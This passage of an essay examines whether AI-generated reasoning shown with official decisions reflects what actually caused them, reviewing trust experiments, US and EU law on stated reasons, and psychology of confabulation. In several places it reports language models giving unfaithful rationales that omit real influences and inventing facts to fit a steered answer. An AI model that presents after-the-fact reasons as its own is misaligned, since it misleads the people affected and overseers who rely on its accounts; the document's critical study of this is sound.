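People who make decisions with a machine's advice also respond to displayed reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers. They decided on each candidate alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned money for each correct answer.

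One group saw only an animation with the words "AI is thinking". A second read a single line of argument leading to the recommendation, and a third read that argument followed by two more. All three groups therefore knew that the AI had reasoned and differed only in how much of the reasoning they saw.

In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which had the largest weight in the formula that determined the correct answer. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating.

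| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, extra human knowledge | Accuracy gained from the extra knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating, but agreement fell less among those who saw reasoning. Agreement did not clearly differ between longer and brief reasoning, which suggests that seeing some reasoning mattered more than its length.

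People disagreed with the AI in 22.7 percent of final decisions when they saw no reasoning and in 18.3 percent when they saw extensive reasoning. The difference of 4.4 percentage points amounts to less than one decision per person over 20 rounds, but it reduces disagreement by about a fifth. An agency that handles thousands of files could lose many justified objections this way.

The accuracy figures measure the improvement from the first 20 rounds to the next 20. Chen, Gao and Liang also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first 20, so part of the smaller improvement may reflect a better start rather than worse decisions later.

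In the licensing office, an officer might have the extra knowledge because she walked past the café last week and saw builders widening the rear exit. The machine's paragraphs about the narrow exit would make her somewhat less likely to act on what she saw. If she signs the refusal because of them, it is not legitimation theater, because the text changed the result by weakening the human check that the office may cite as a safeguard. It is not known whether experienced officials would react as these participants did, and the researchers thought that expertise could make people either more or less resistant.

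### Accepting right and wrong answers

In *Revealing AI Reasoning*, participants had reason to trust the AI in the first 20 rounds and to doubt it in the next 20. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) varied whether the AI's answer was correct. They gave 125 people with a high school education eight difficult problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, and most could not solve the problems themselves.

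The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. The baseline group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model had written afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
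|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures provide little support for this. False trust was highest in the baseline group, and people who read the full trace accepted more right answers but about the same share of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by less than 4 percentage points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be chance.

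People who read the two-sided explanation accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the baseline group. This is promising, but both differences were about 7 points, well within the range of chance. An office that adopted this format would publish the machine's best case for granting the licence beside its case for refusing it.

Palod and colleagues also asked whether the text had helped people understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83 percent), which were post-hoc rationalizations that a different model had written after R1 had answered. The full traces were the most likely to have influenced the answer, but they had the lowest rate, at 56.5 percent.

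### Noticing flaws in the reasoning

A reader who spots a bad argument can discount it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how often 800 people did so. Each participant saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

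Participants noticed contradictions 69 percent of the time and made-up details 66 percent of the time, but missing steps only 39 percent. Some of these detections were probably guesses, since 15.5 percent of those who read sound reasoning also reported an error. Missing steps were also the most common flaw the researchers found in reasoning that six models had written without planted errors.

Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Flaws in the reasoning also lowered trust, but mattered less. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 3.23 for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing and 2.22 when a detail was invented. Among people who read flawed reasoning, average trust was 1.99 for those who noticed the error and 3.12 for those who missed it, close to the rating for sound reasoning.

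The correlation does not show that people agreed first and then stopped checking. A convincing argument could have produced both the agreement and the trust, and the researchers asked about one immediately after the other. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying it increased trust compared with showing only a verdict.

The effect of tone is clearer because the researchers assigned tone at random. Confident wording reduced error detection to 40.5 percent, from 47 percent with the original wording, but hardly changed agreement or trust. An office could therefore make errors in its letters harder to notice by having the model write "clearly" and "without doubt".

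The café owner would find the most serious omission, that of the inspector's note, harder to detect than any omission in this experiment. A careful reader can sometimes see that an argument lacks a step, but an argument about the exit can seem complete without the note.

### When readers are right to trust more

It can be reasonable to trust a decision more because it comes with reasons. The café owner can measure her exit, and an office that prints a checkable reason risks embarrassment if the reason is wrong. If offices that give reasons usually decide more carefully than those that don't, reasons are evidence of care, and people should give them some weight. In the first half of the hiring experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more. The AI was more accurate than they were, and their own accuracy improved slightly.

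This defence is weaker when a machine can easily produce a fluent rationale for any conclusion, because the rationale is then poor evidence that anyone took care. Checking that the stated reason is true also doesn't show that it led to the decision. If the owner finds that the exit is too narrow, she knows that the office had an adequate reason to refuse, but not that this was why it refused.

To tell warranted from unwarranted trust, researchers have to vary the quality of the decision separately from the display. Palod and colleagues did this by including wrong answers in every group. Their figures allow a simple calculation:

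improvement in judgment = change in acceptance of right answers − change in acceptance of wrong answers

With the full trace, acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points and acceptance of wrong answers fell by 0.2, an improvement of 14.8. With the one-sided argument, the two rates rose by 13.6 and 3.8 points, an improvement of 9.8. A display that raised both rates by 10 points would show no improvement, because people would trust the AI more without getting better at recognizing its mistakes. Earlier work by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, found that people relied more on both right and wrong answers when a model gave explanations. They relied less on wrong answers when they could see sources or inconsistencies in the explanation.

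This calculation isn't possible for the German and Irish experiments, because the researchers did not vary whether the decisions were correct. The experiments show that explanations made people more accepting of the decisions, but not whether people were right to accept them.

A reader could recognize every correct answer and still be unable to tell whether the displayed reasoning influenced the decision. Researchers could test how much that influence matters to people by sending everyone the same refusal and the same four paragraphs of reasoning, but telling half of them that the office had decided before it ran the model. If that half appealed more often, the other half's acceptance would have depended partly on believing that the office had used the reasoning. None of the experiments described here included this comparison.

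The closest evidence is a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw a single response from a language model trusted it equally whether its explanation was genuine or unfaithful. If the same is true of official letters, people would accept an office's decision as readily when it wrote its reasons afterward as when those reasons led to the decision.

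## Laws that require the actual reasons for a decision

People who read an official letter usually can't tell whether the reasons in it led to the decision, so some laws require institutions to give the reasons they actually acted on. In the US, the main such laws apply to federal agencies and lenders. In the EU, similar rules cover many automated decisions by public bodies and private companies.

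### Grounds an agency cannot change later

US courts judge a federal agency's action by the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a case about a utility company reorganizing under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The company's managers had bought shares in it during the reorganization, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company because it thought court precedents on managers' duties required the refusal. The Supreme Court read the precedents differently. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's own experience with reorganizations, but the justices would not consider that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it issued the order.

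The case went back to the SEC, which reached the same result on the new ground. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947, so the managers still did not get their stock.

*Chenery* determines which reason a court will examine, but not whether that reason caused the decision. It excludes reasons that lawyers think of after a lawsuit has begun. A reason that an official adds on the day she signs still counts, even if she made up her mind weeks earlier. A language model can write such a reason in seconds.

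### The census citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The census determines how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, and the Census Bureau expected the question to discourage some noncitizens from responding. Ross wrote that the Department of Justice (DOJ) had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which forbids diluting the votes of minorities. States, cities and immigrant groups sued. The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) decided the case, *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

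A memo that the government itself filed first undermined Ross's explanation. In June 2018 the government gave the trial court its administrative record, which included DOJ's December 2017 request for the citizenship question. Shortly afterwards, it added a memo in which Ross disclosed that he had been considering adding the question since early 2017 and had asked whether DOJ would request it. The plaintiffs argued that the original record must be incomplete. The trial judge ordered the government to complete it, which added more than 12,000 pages, and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials under oath.

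The new evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question before he found the reason he gave for it. He began working on it about a week after taking office, and nothing in the record connects that early work with the Voting Rights Act. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw his task as to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and DOJ's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Act. DOJ's Civil Rights Division expressed interest only after Ross himself contacted the Attorney General, and its letter drew heavily on contributions from Ross's department. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of meeting DOJ's stated need, DOJ declined.

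Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived". He quoted an earlier opinion, writing that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free".

According to the list of votes in Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), four justices joined Roberts in holding that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence, and the other four joined him in rejecting the explanation for it as a pretext. Only Roberts took both positions, so in his view the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

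The ruling sent the matter back to Ross's department and left it free to try again with a genuine reason. But the government had said it needed to finalize the form by the end of June 2019, and the ruling came on 27 June. On 2 July DOJ announced that the form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The plaintiffs got the result they wanted partly because the government had run out of time.

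### How rarely courts look behind the stated reason

Roberts wrote that courts should normally avoid looking beyond an agency's own explanation and record into officials' motives, because doing so intrudes on another branch of government. A court needs a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before it can question officials about their thinking. Even in the census case, Roberts thought the trial judge had allowed such questioning too early, although the 12,000 pages later justified most of what took place, and Ross never had to testify.

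An agency may also have reasons that it doesn't state. Roberts saw nothing improper in a new secretary arriving with a policy in mind and asking lawyers to find a legal basis for it. He objected because the only reason Ross gave seemed to have played no real part in the decision. This standard is more lenient than the second condition for legitimation theater. If an agency has two sufficient reasons and publishes only one, the published reason makes no difference to the outcome, but a court would probably accept it.

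Justice Clarence Thomas thought that even this went too far. He wrote that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Because opponents of any policy can allege pretext, Thomas feared that courts would face endless demands for internal documents. Roberts answered that the duty to give reasons is pointless if agencies can satisfy it with invented ones. Both concerns are reasonable, and the high threshold for questioning officials is a compromise between them. But most pretexts will probably survive, because plaintiffs need evidence of bad faith before they can obtain the documents most likely to prove it.

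AI could make a pretext easier to produce but also easier to prove. An official who asks a model to "write reasons for refusing this application" leaves a written record of a search for a rationale, much like the policy director's. Asking "should we grant or refuse?" instead leaves evidence of a real inquiry, at least if the official had not already decided. Such prompts can help a court only if the agency keeps them and includes them in the record, which the government did not do at first in the NEH case.

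### A ten-euro phone contract in Vienna

European data protection law gives individuals a more direct right to the truth about an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman identified as CK. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough.

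CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this inadequate in 2019, but the city authority in charge of enforcing the judgment decided the company had already done enough.

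When CK challenged this, a Vienna court noticed that the information she had received indicated very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her because of a bad assessment. The explanation therefore seemed to describe a different calculation from the one that had decided her case.

The EU judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the phone company had used a different assessment from the one she had seen, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result. She also had to be able to understand which of her personal data it had used. The complexity of its system did not excuse Dun & Bradstreet from explaining, but a formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

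Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this claim must give the protected information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets to people in CK's position was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The Vienna court had asked whether information counts as meaningful only if the person can determine that the decision was really based on it. Its expert thought CK should also receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The EU judges required a true explanation but did not rule that CK must be able to verify it herself.

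### Whether a model's rationale would be enough

The judgment concerned a credit score, so its application to language models has to be inferred from its reasoning. Suppose the licensing office is in the EU and a model decides the café owner's application using her personal data, without human involvement. The four paragraphs in her letter would easily meet the requirement to be concise and intelligible. The model's full reasoning trace might fail it, because the trace could resemble the detailed account of every step that the judges thought unsuitable.

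The word "actually" makes this standard difficult to meet, because the paragraphs about the exit and the noise are the model's account of its reasons, and models often leave out influences that changed their answers. If the inspector's note contained personal data about the owner and affected the result, she could not learn from a letter that omitted it which of her data the office had used. A generated rationale could meet the standard if it happened to be accurate, but the office could not show its accuracy merely by producing it.

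The judgment also suggests a better approach. The judges wrote that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The office could provide this by changing the file and running the model again. The numbers in this example are invented:

| File given to the model | Answers of "refuse" in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original file | 96 |
| Exit widened | 93 |
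| Noise complaints removed | 90 |
| Inspector's note removed | 14 |

Given these results, to be honest in its letter, the office would tell the owner that the inspector's recommendation had mattered far more than her exit. It would not need to know whether the model's written reasoning had any effect, because the test compares only the file with the answer. The office could therefore satisfy the judges with an accurate explanation and still publish four paragraphs that played no part in the decision.

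The GDPR right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an office could try to avoid it by having an officer approve each answer. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU Court of Justice limited this workaround by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Showing that requires evidence of how much the score influences the lender's decisions, such as how often the lender departs from it.

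### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Under Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, a person can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in reaching a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the organization using the system based the decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

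An explanation of the system's role should cover the second link. An office that follows the model in nearly every case would have to describe that role differently from one that uses it only to summarize files. But the right applies only to decisions based on the system's output. If the head of the office had already decided on Monday, he could argue that the output played no part and so he owed no explanation of it, but he would then have to admit that the published reasons were not the real ones.

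Article 86 covers only certain systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education, migration and credit. The café owner would probably have no claim under it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, mentions tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences as an example of systems outside the high-risk group.

The amendment also makes it uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply. It postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter, and according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On that reading, Article 86 already applies. However, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* indicates that the postponement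 also covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. It is safer for anyone who needs to rely on the right to assume the later date.

BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 should meet the standard set in CK's case. This would help, because the article does not contain the word "actually". BEUC also wants organizations to provide explanations without being asked, and warns that the right could become a formality if there are no clear guidelines. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so people with a claim under the GDPR would use that instead.

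### Why a US lender said no

US lenders had to explain refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. If a person made the decision, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person reviewed.

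A lender that uses a points-based score can identify these factors by arithmetic, but the answer depends partly on the comparison it chooses. The commentary accepts comparing the applicant either with people who only just passed or with everyone who applied. In this invented example, the pass mark is 60 and more points are better.

| Factor | Applicant | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
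|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 34 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Time in current job | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 42 | 61 | 70 |

The applicant's biggest gap is 12 points on debt when compared with people who barely passed, and 14 points on income when compared with all applicants. The lender could properly list either factor first, since both lowered the score. If a lender's system uses dozens of factors but its letters list only four, the two methods could produce quite different letters, and both would be lawful.

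A language model that reads bank statements and outputs "decline" assigns no points that the lender can compare. If the lender copies the model's stated reason into the letter, it risks naming a factor that had little effect. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, took the position that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when their models are complex. Instead of copying the stated reason, a lender could change one fact at a time, as in the café example, and report the changes that altered the output. But lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so even an accurate letter may give the reason in only a few words, such as "length of employment".

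### Decisions and evidence beyond these rules

Many private decisions fall outside these laws, especially in the US. *Chenery* and the census ruling apply to federal agencies, and the credit rules apply to lenders. A private employer in the US can usually reject a job applicant with no stated reason or with an AI-written rationale. The GDPR covers private companies too, but its rules on automated decisions may not apply to an employer whose staff seriously review each application.

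Even where these laws apply, none of them requires anyone to measure whether a model's reasoning produced its answer. The plaintiffs in the census case could show that Ross's reason came late because people had written emails about looking for one and could testify about it. A court can order an agency to hand over its prompts and the model's replies, but it can't question the model as it would a witness. Asking the model why it answered "refuse" would only produce another rationale, which could be as unreliable as those that Hao and colleagues collected. A judge who wanted to know whether the four paragraphs had affected the answer would need an expert to rerun the same version of the model with the reasoning removed or altered. The expert could do this only if the office had kept the file, the prompt and access to that version.

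## Whether reasons must have caused a decision to justify it

Some laws require people to give their actual reasons for a decision, on the assumption that they can. Psychologists have found that people often can't, even when they try to be honest, so it may seem unfair to expect more of a machine. Some legal philosophers also think requiring the actual reasons is misplaced, because good reasons can justify a decision whether or not they caused it.

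### What people leave out of their explanations

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study presented to passers-by as a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

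Another of their experiments resembles the hint tests on language models. They had 81 students memorize word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name things such as a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

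People can also credit the wrong influence. Nisbett and Wilson recount a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier had first given some participants another hint by twirling a weight on a cord, which did not help people solve the problem. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the useful one had influenced them.

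Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of their judgments from general ideas about what usually causes such judgments, rather than observing the causes directly. The inference is correct when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. An officer who refuses a licence because of an obvious fire hazard will probably give that reason, but she may not realize that the applicant's manner also influenced her.

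Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, suggests that it may have been reasonable for shoppers in the stockings experiment to choose a pair and defend it, because they had been asked the impossible question of which of four identical pairs was best. This explanation works less well for the detergent question, which was easy to answer. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't measure how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

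### Defending a photograph they had not chosen

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the researcher used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice.

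Participants immediately noticed 46 of the 354 switches, or 13 percent. Including switches they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26 percent. Even when they had unlimited time and the two faces looked quite different, they immediately noticed no more than 27 percent.

Some explanations mentioned features found only in the wrong photograph. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might say he chose her for her dark hair, which cannot have caused his choice. Other explanations fitted only the original photograph, so some memory of the real choice could survive. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations for switched and unswitched photographs.

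Johansson and colleagues considered whether people usually make up such explanations, even when nobody has switched the photographs, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Someone who is holding the photograph she chose and describes its attractive features will often be right about her reasons.

The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. They noticed at most half even when the two samples were very different, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the faces experiment had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too polite to say so. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many participants still fail to notice switches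 when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure.

These experiments are good evidence that people can sincerely give reasons that did not influence their choices. But choosing between two faces or jams requires little deliberation, while an official deciding on a licence may have notes and a rule to follow.

### The argument for a causal requirement

The case against legitimation theater can be set out in five premises, applied here to the café owner's refusal:

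1. The office presents the machine's deliberation as the ground of its decision.
2. A deliberation that could not have changed the decision was not its ground.
3. This deliberation could not have changed the decision.
4. The café owner accepts the decision because she believes the deliberation was its ground.
5. Acceptance is unearned if it depends on a false belief that the office gave her.

So the office has not earned her acceptance. The refusal may still have been correct, since her exit may be too narrow.

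Premise 3 is a factual claim that the office's records or a rerun of the model may settle. Premise 4 is also factual, but less certain. People might accept a decision just as readily if they knew that its reasons came afterwards, and the experiments on readers did not rule this out. An owner who measures her exit, finds it too narrow and accepts the refusal for that reason is also not relying on a false belief.

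Philosophers would mostly dispute premise 2, because "ground" can mean either what led the office to refuse or a fact that supports refusing. A deliberation that had no influence on the decision is not its ground in the first sense, but it may still describe a ground in the second.

### Discovery and justification

The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge reaches a decision (discovery) from how the judge publicly defends it (justification). According to *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions* (Silveira, 2014), Wasserstrom wanted to settle a dispute between two schools of legal thought, the Formalists and the American Realists. He thought the Formalists had studied justification, while the Realists had studied discovery.

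Several philosophers separated the question of what caused a decision from the question of what justified it, and concentrated on justification. Neil MacCormick wrote that what prompts a judge to favour one side "is quite a different matter" from whether good reasons support that side. For Joseph Raz, what mattered was that someone did what a reason required, even if by chance. Martin Golding thought it would be unfortunate if a judge did not believe the reasons in an opinion, but irrelevant to whether the decision was justifiable.

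Mathematics is the clearest example in favour of the view that reasons can justify a decision without having caused it. In a passage that Nisbett and Wilson quote, Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, when he had not been thinking about mathematics. The way the idea came to him doesn't count against the result, because other mathematicians can check the proof.

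Some licensing decisions can be checked in the same way. If the law requires the office to refuse any café whose exit is narrower than 90 centimetres, and this café's exit measures 80, the refusal is correct whatever the head of the office decided on Monday. But if the law only permits a refusal on this ground, the width alone does not show that the refusal is correct, because the office must choose which cafés with narrow exits to refuse.

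Suppose 40 cafés with equally narrow exits apply for licences, and recent immigrants run half of them. The office refuses 18 of the 20 immigrant-run cafés and 6 of the others. All 24 refusal letters truthfully cite the narrow exit, which is a lawful reason to refuse. Since all 40 cafés have narrow exits, the exit does not explain why the office refused some and licensed others, but a reader could not detect the discrimination from any one letter.

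A defender of Wasserstrom's distinction could reply that equal treatment is part of justification, so the refusals were never properly justified. The reply is fair, but checking for equal treatment requires finding out what led officials to refuse some licences and grant others. At least where officials have discretion, people can't fully assess the justification without knowing something about what caused the decision.

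The café owner also needs the operative reasons, the ones that led to the refusal, to appeal or apply again. If she appeals, she may prove that her exit is wide enough and still lose because the office has decided to allow no more late licences on her street. If she wants to apply again, she may pay for a wider exit when her only real chance is to move. If the office had mentioned the limit in its letter, she could have challenged it or saved her money.

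Other philosophers doubt that discovery and justification can be kept apart. Silveira describes Bruce Anderson's view that judges move back and forth between finding possible answers and testing them, and that testing often produces new ideas. Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases, people should assess whether the decision-maker reached the decision responsibly. Silveira adds that a reason can belong to both discovery and justification. If an officer refuses because of the exit, and the exit is a good reason for refusing, publishing that reason satisfies both sides of the argument.

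### Sincerity without causation

Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, defends a position between these two. Judges must give at least one reason they believe is sufficient to justify their decision, and must not give any they do not believe are sufficient. But the reasons they give don't have to be the ones that led them to the decision.

Schwartzman gives the example of a judge who thinks either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. The judge prefers the first, but two colleagues reject it, so the judge writes an opinion for all three based on the second. Schwartzman considers the opinion sincere even though it omits the judge's preferred reason, because the judge believes the stated reason is sufficient.

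His argument begins with courts' power to use force. People subject to that force are owed reasons that they can understand and, at least in principle, accept. Judges are more likely to give good reasons if they believe them, and insincere reasons keep the real ones from public criticism. Litigants seem to value reasons too. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals court judge, reported that her court offered an immediate decision to parties willing to do without an opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

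Some judges and scholars argue that insincere judicial opinions can be worthwhile if they maintain public confidence or persuade people to obey controversial rulings. The same argument could be made for displayed AI reasoning that justifies a good decision without having caused it. Schwartzman replies that public support for a court differs from a moral right to use force, and that sincerity probably doesn't threaten this support. The first point would hold even if the second, which is a prediction, turned out to be wrong.

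Schwartzman's rule would still allow the office to mislead the café owner. The head of the office may honestly believe that the narrow exit is enough to refuse her, even though he refused because of the limit on late licences. Giving the exit as a reason would then be sincere by Schwartzman's definition, but she still could not challenge the limit. The office could avoid misleading her about what decided her case by writing "We have stopped granting late licences on your street, and your exit would also have been enough for us to refuse".

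Sincerity also requires someone who believes the reasons. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but an officer can read its four paragraphs and decide whether she thinks they justify a refusal. If the letter goes out unread, no official has vouched for its reasons. Krotoszynski (2022) argues that insincere reasons are worse from a federal judge than from a politician, because voters don't elect federal judges and can't remove them. The same argument applies to an unelected licensing officer, and even more to the software she uses.

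### Hunches, and opinions that cannot be written

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that in difficult cases he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch". After the hunch came, he looked for legal categories to support the result, and the reasoning appeared only in the written opinion. He said other judges did the same.

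In one patent case, Hutcheson announced in court that he would wait for a hunch about whether a device was a real invention. He decided that it was, and wrote an opinion so full of legal reasoning that, by his account, both sides accepted the result.

His opinion may have been legitimation theater, but his decision still responded to the case. The hunch came after he had studied the evidence, and a different device might have led to a different hunch. His decision is closer to that of a model that settles on "refuse" as soon as it has read the file than to the one the head of the licensing office made on Monday, before anyone ran the model. The file's contents can affect the model's answer even if the paragraphs written afterwards do not.

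*Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) treats intuition as a skill that, when good, repeatedly guides people to the right path. But irrelevant things can also influence a hunch. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a European accent and was warm in one interview and cold in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more and thought it had lowered their opinion of him, when in fact his coldness had lowered their opinion of his accent. A judge could be just as wrong about why a witness seemed unreliable, and sincerely give the wrong reason in a written opinion.

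Writing reasons after a hunch can still provide a check on it. Hutcheson noted that a judge must find a category that at least appears to support the result, and cannot invent one. Judges sometimes change a result because the opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot produce a convincing argument for that result. The written reasoning is then an input to the decision, even though it began after a provisional one, because it could have changed the outcome.

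Suppose 20 of a judge's 100 hunches are wrong. She cannot write a convincing opinion for 8 of the wrong ones and 2 of the right ones, so she sets those 10 cases aside to reconsider. Of the 90 decisions she issues straight away, 12 are wrong, which lowers her error rate from 20 to about 13 percent.

A language model asked to justify all 100 results would probably write 100 fluent opinions. It might invent facts to fit a result, as some models did when researchers steered their answers. Writing an opinion therefore checks a result only if the attempt can fail. An office could make failure possible by having someone verify every factual statement in the model's draft and reopening the case whenever the verified facts do not support the result.

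### Explaining before and after deciding

Expecting to have to explain a decision can affect the decision before any explanation is written. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research on how people's judgments change when they must answer for them. They found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions.

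Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. People think more self-critically when they know, before deciding, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know. They also need to be under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

Before she has decided, someone who doesn't know what her audience thinks has to anticipate objections from several sides, and can still change her mind. If she knows its views, she can simply adopt them. Once she has committed herself, the easiest way to prepare for questions is to collect arguments for what she did. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a study, based on a murder trial, in which people benefited from having to justify their judgment only if they knew beforehand that they would have to.

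An office that requires written reasons may therefore get better decisions even if the final text does not record every cause. But it could lose this benefit by letting a model write the reasons. An officer who knows that the model will supply four finished paragraphs with every file has less need to prepare her own explanation. To keep the benefit, the office could tell officers in advance that a reviewer may question them about any file, and have them write a short provisional view before they see the model's answer.

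### Rationalization as a way to learn

The psychologist Fiery Cushman goes further and argues in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that inventing reasons after acting can be useful. On his account, instinct, habit and social norms often lead people to act sensibly without reasoning. If people then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action rational, and adopt them, they gain information they can use later. For example, an infant may pull back from a high edge by instinct alone and then conclude that heights are dangerous. That belief is true and useful, although it did not cause the movement.

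An experienced officer may similarly feel uneasy about a floor plan before she knows why. If she later settles on "one exit for sixty seats" as the reason, she may have found a good rule for future files, even if that reason did not cause her unease.

How often this works is uncertain. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a reply to Cushman, argues that the benefit depends on the subject and is unlikely in many important applications. Stafford points out that the measured effects are small. In one experiment Cushman uses as an illustration, people's ratings moved only about 1 percent of the scale to match what they believed they had chosen. The shift was about 11 to 13 percent in two classic experiments from the 1950s.

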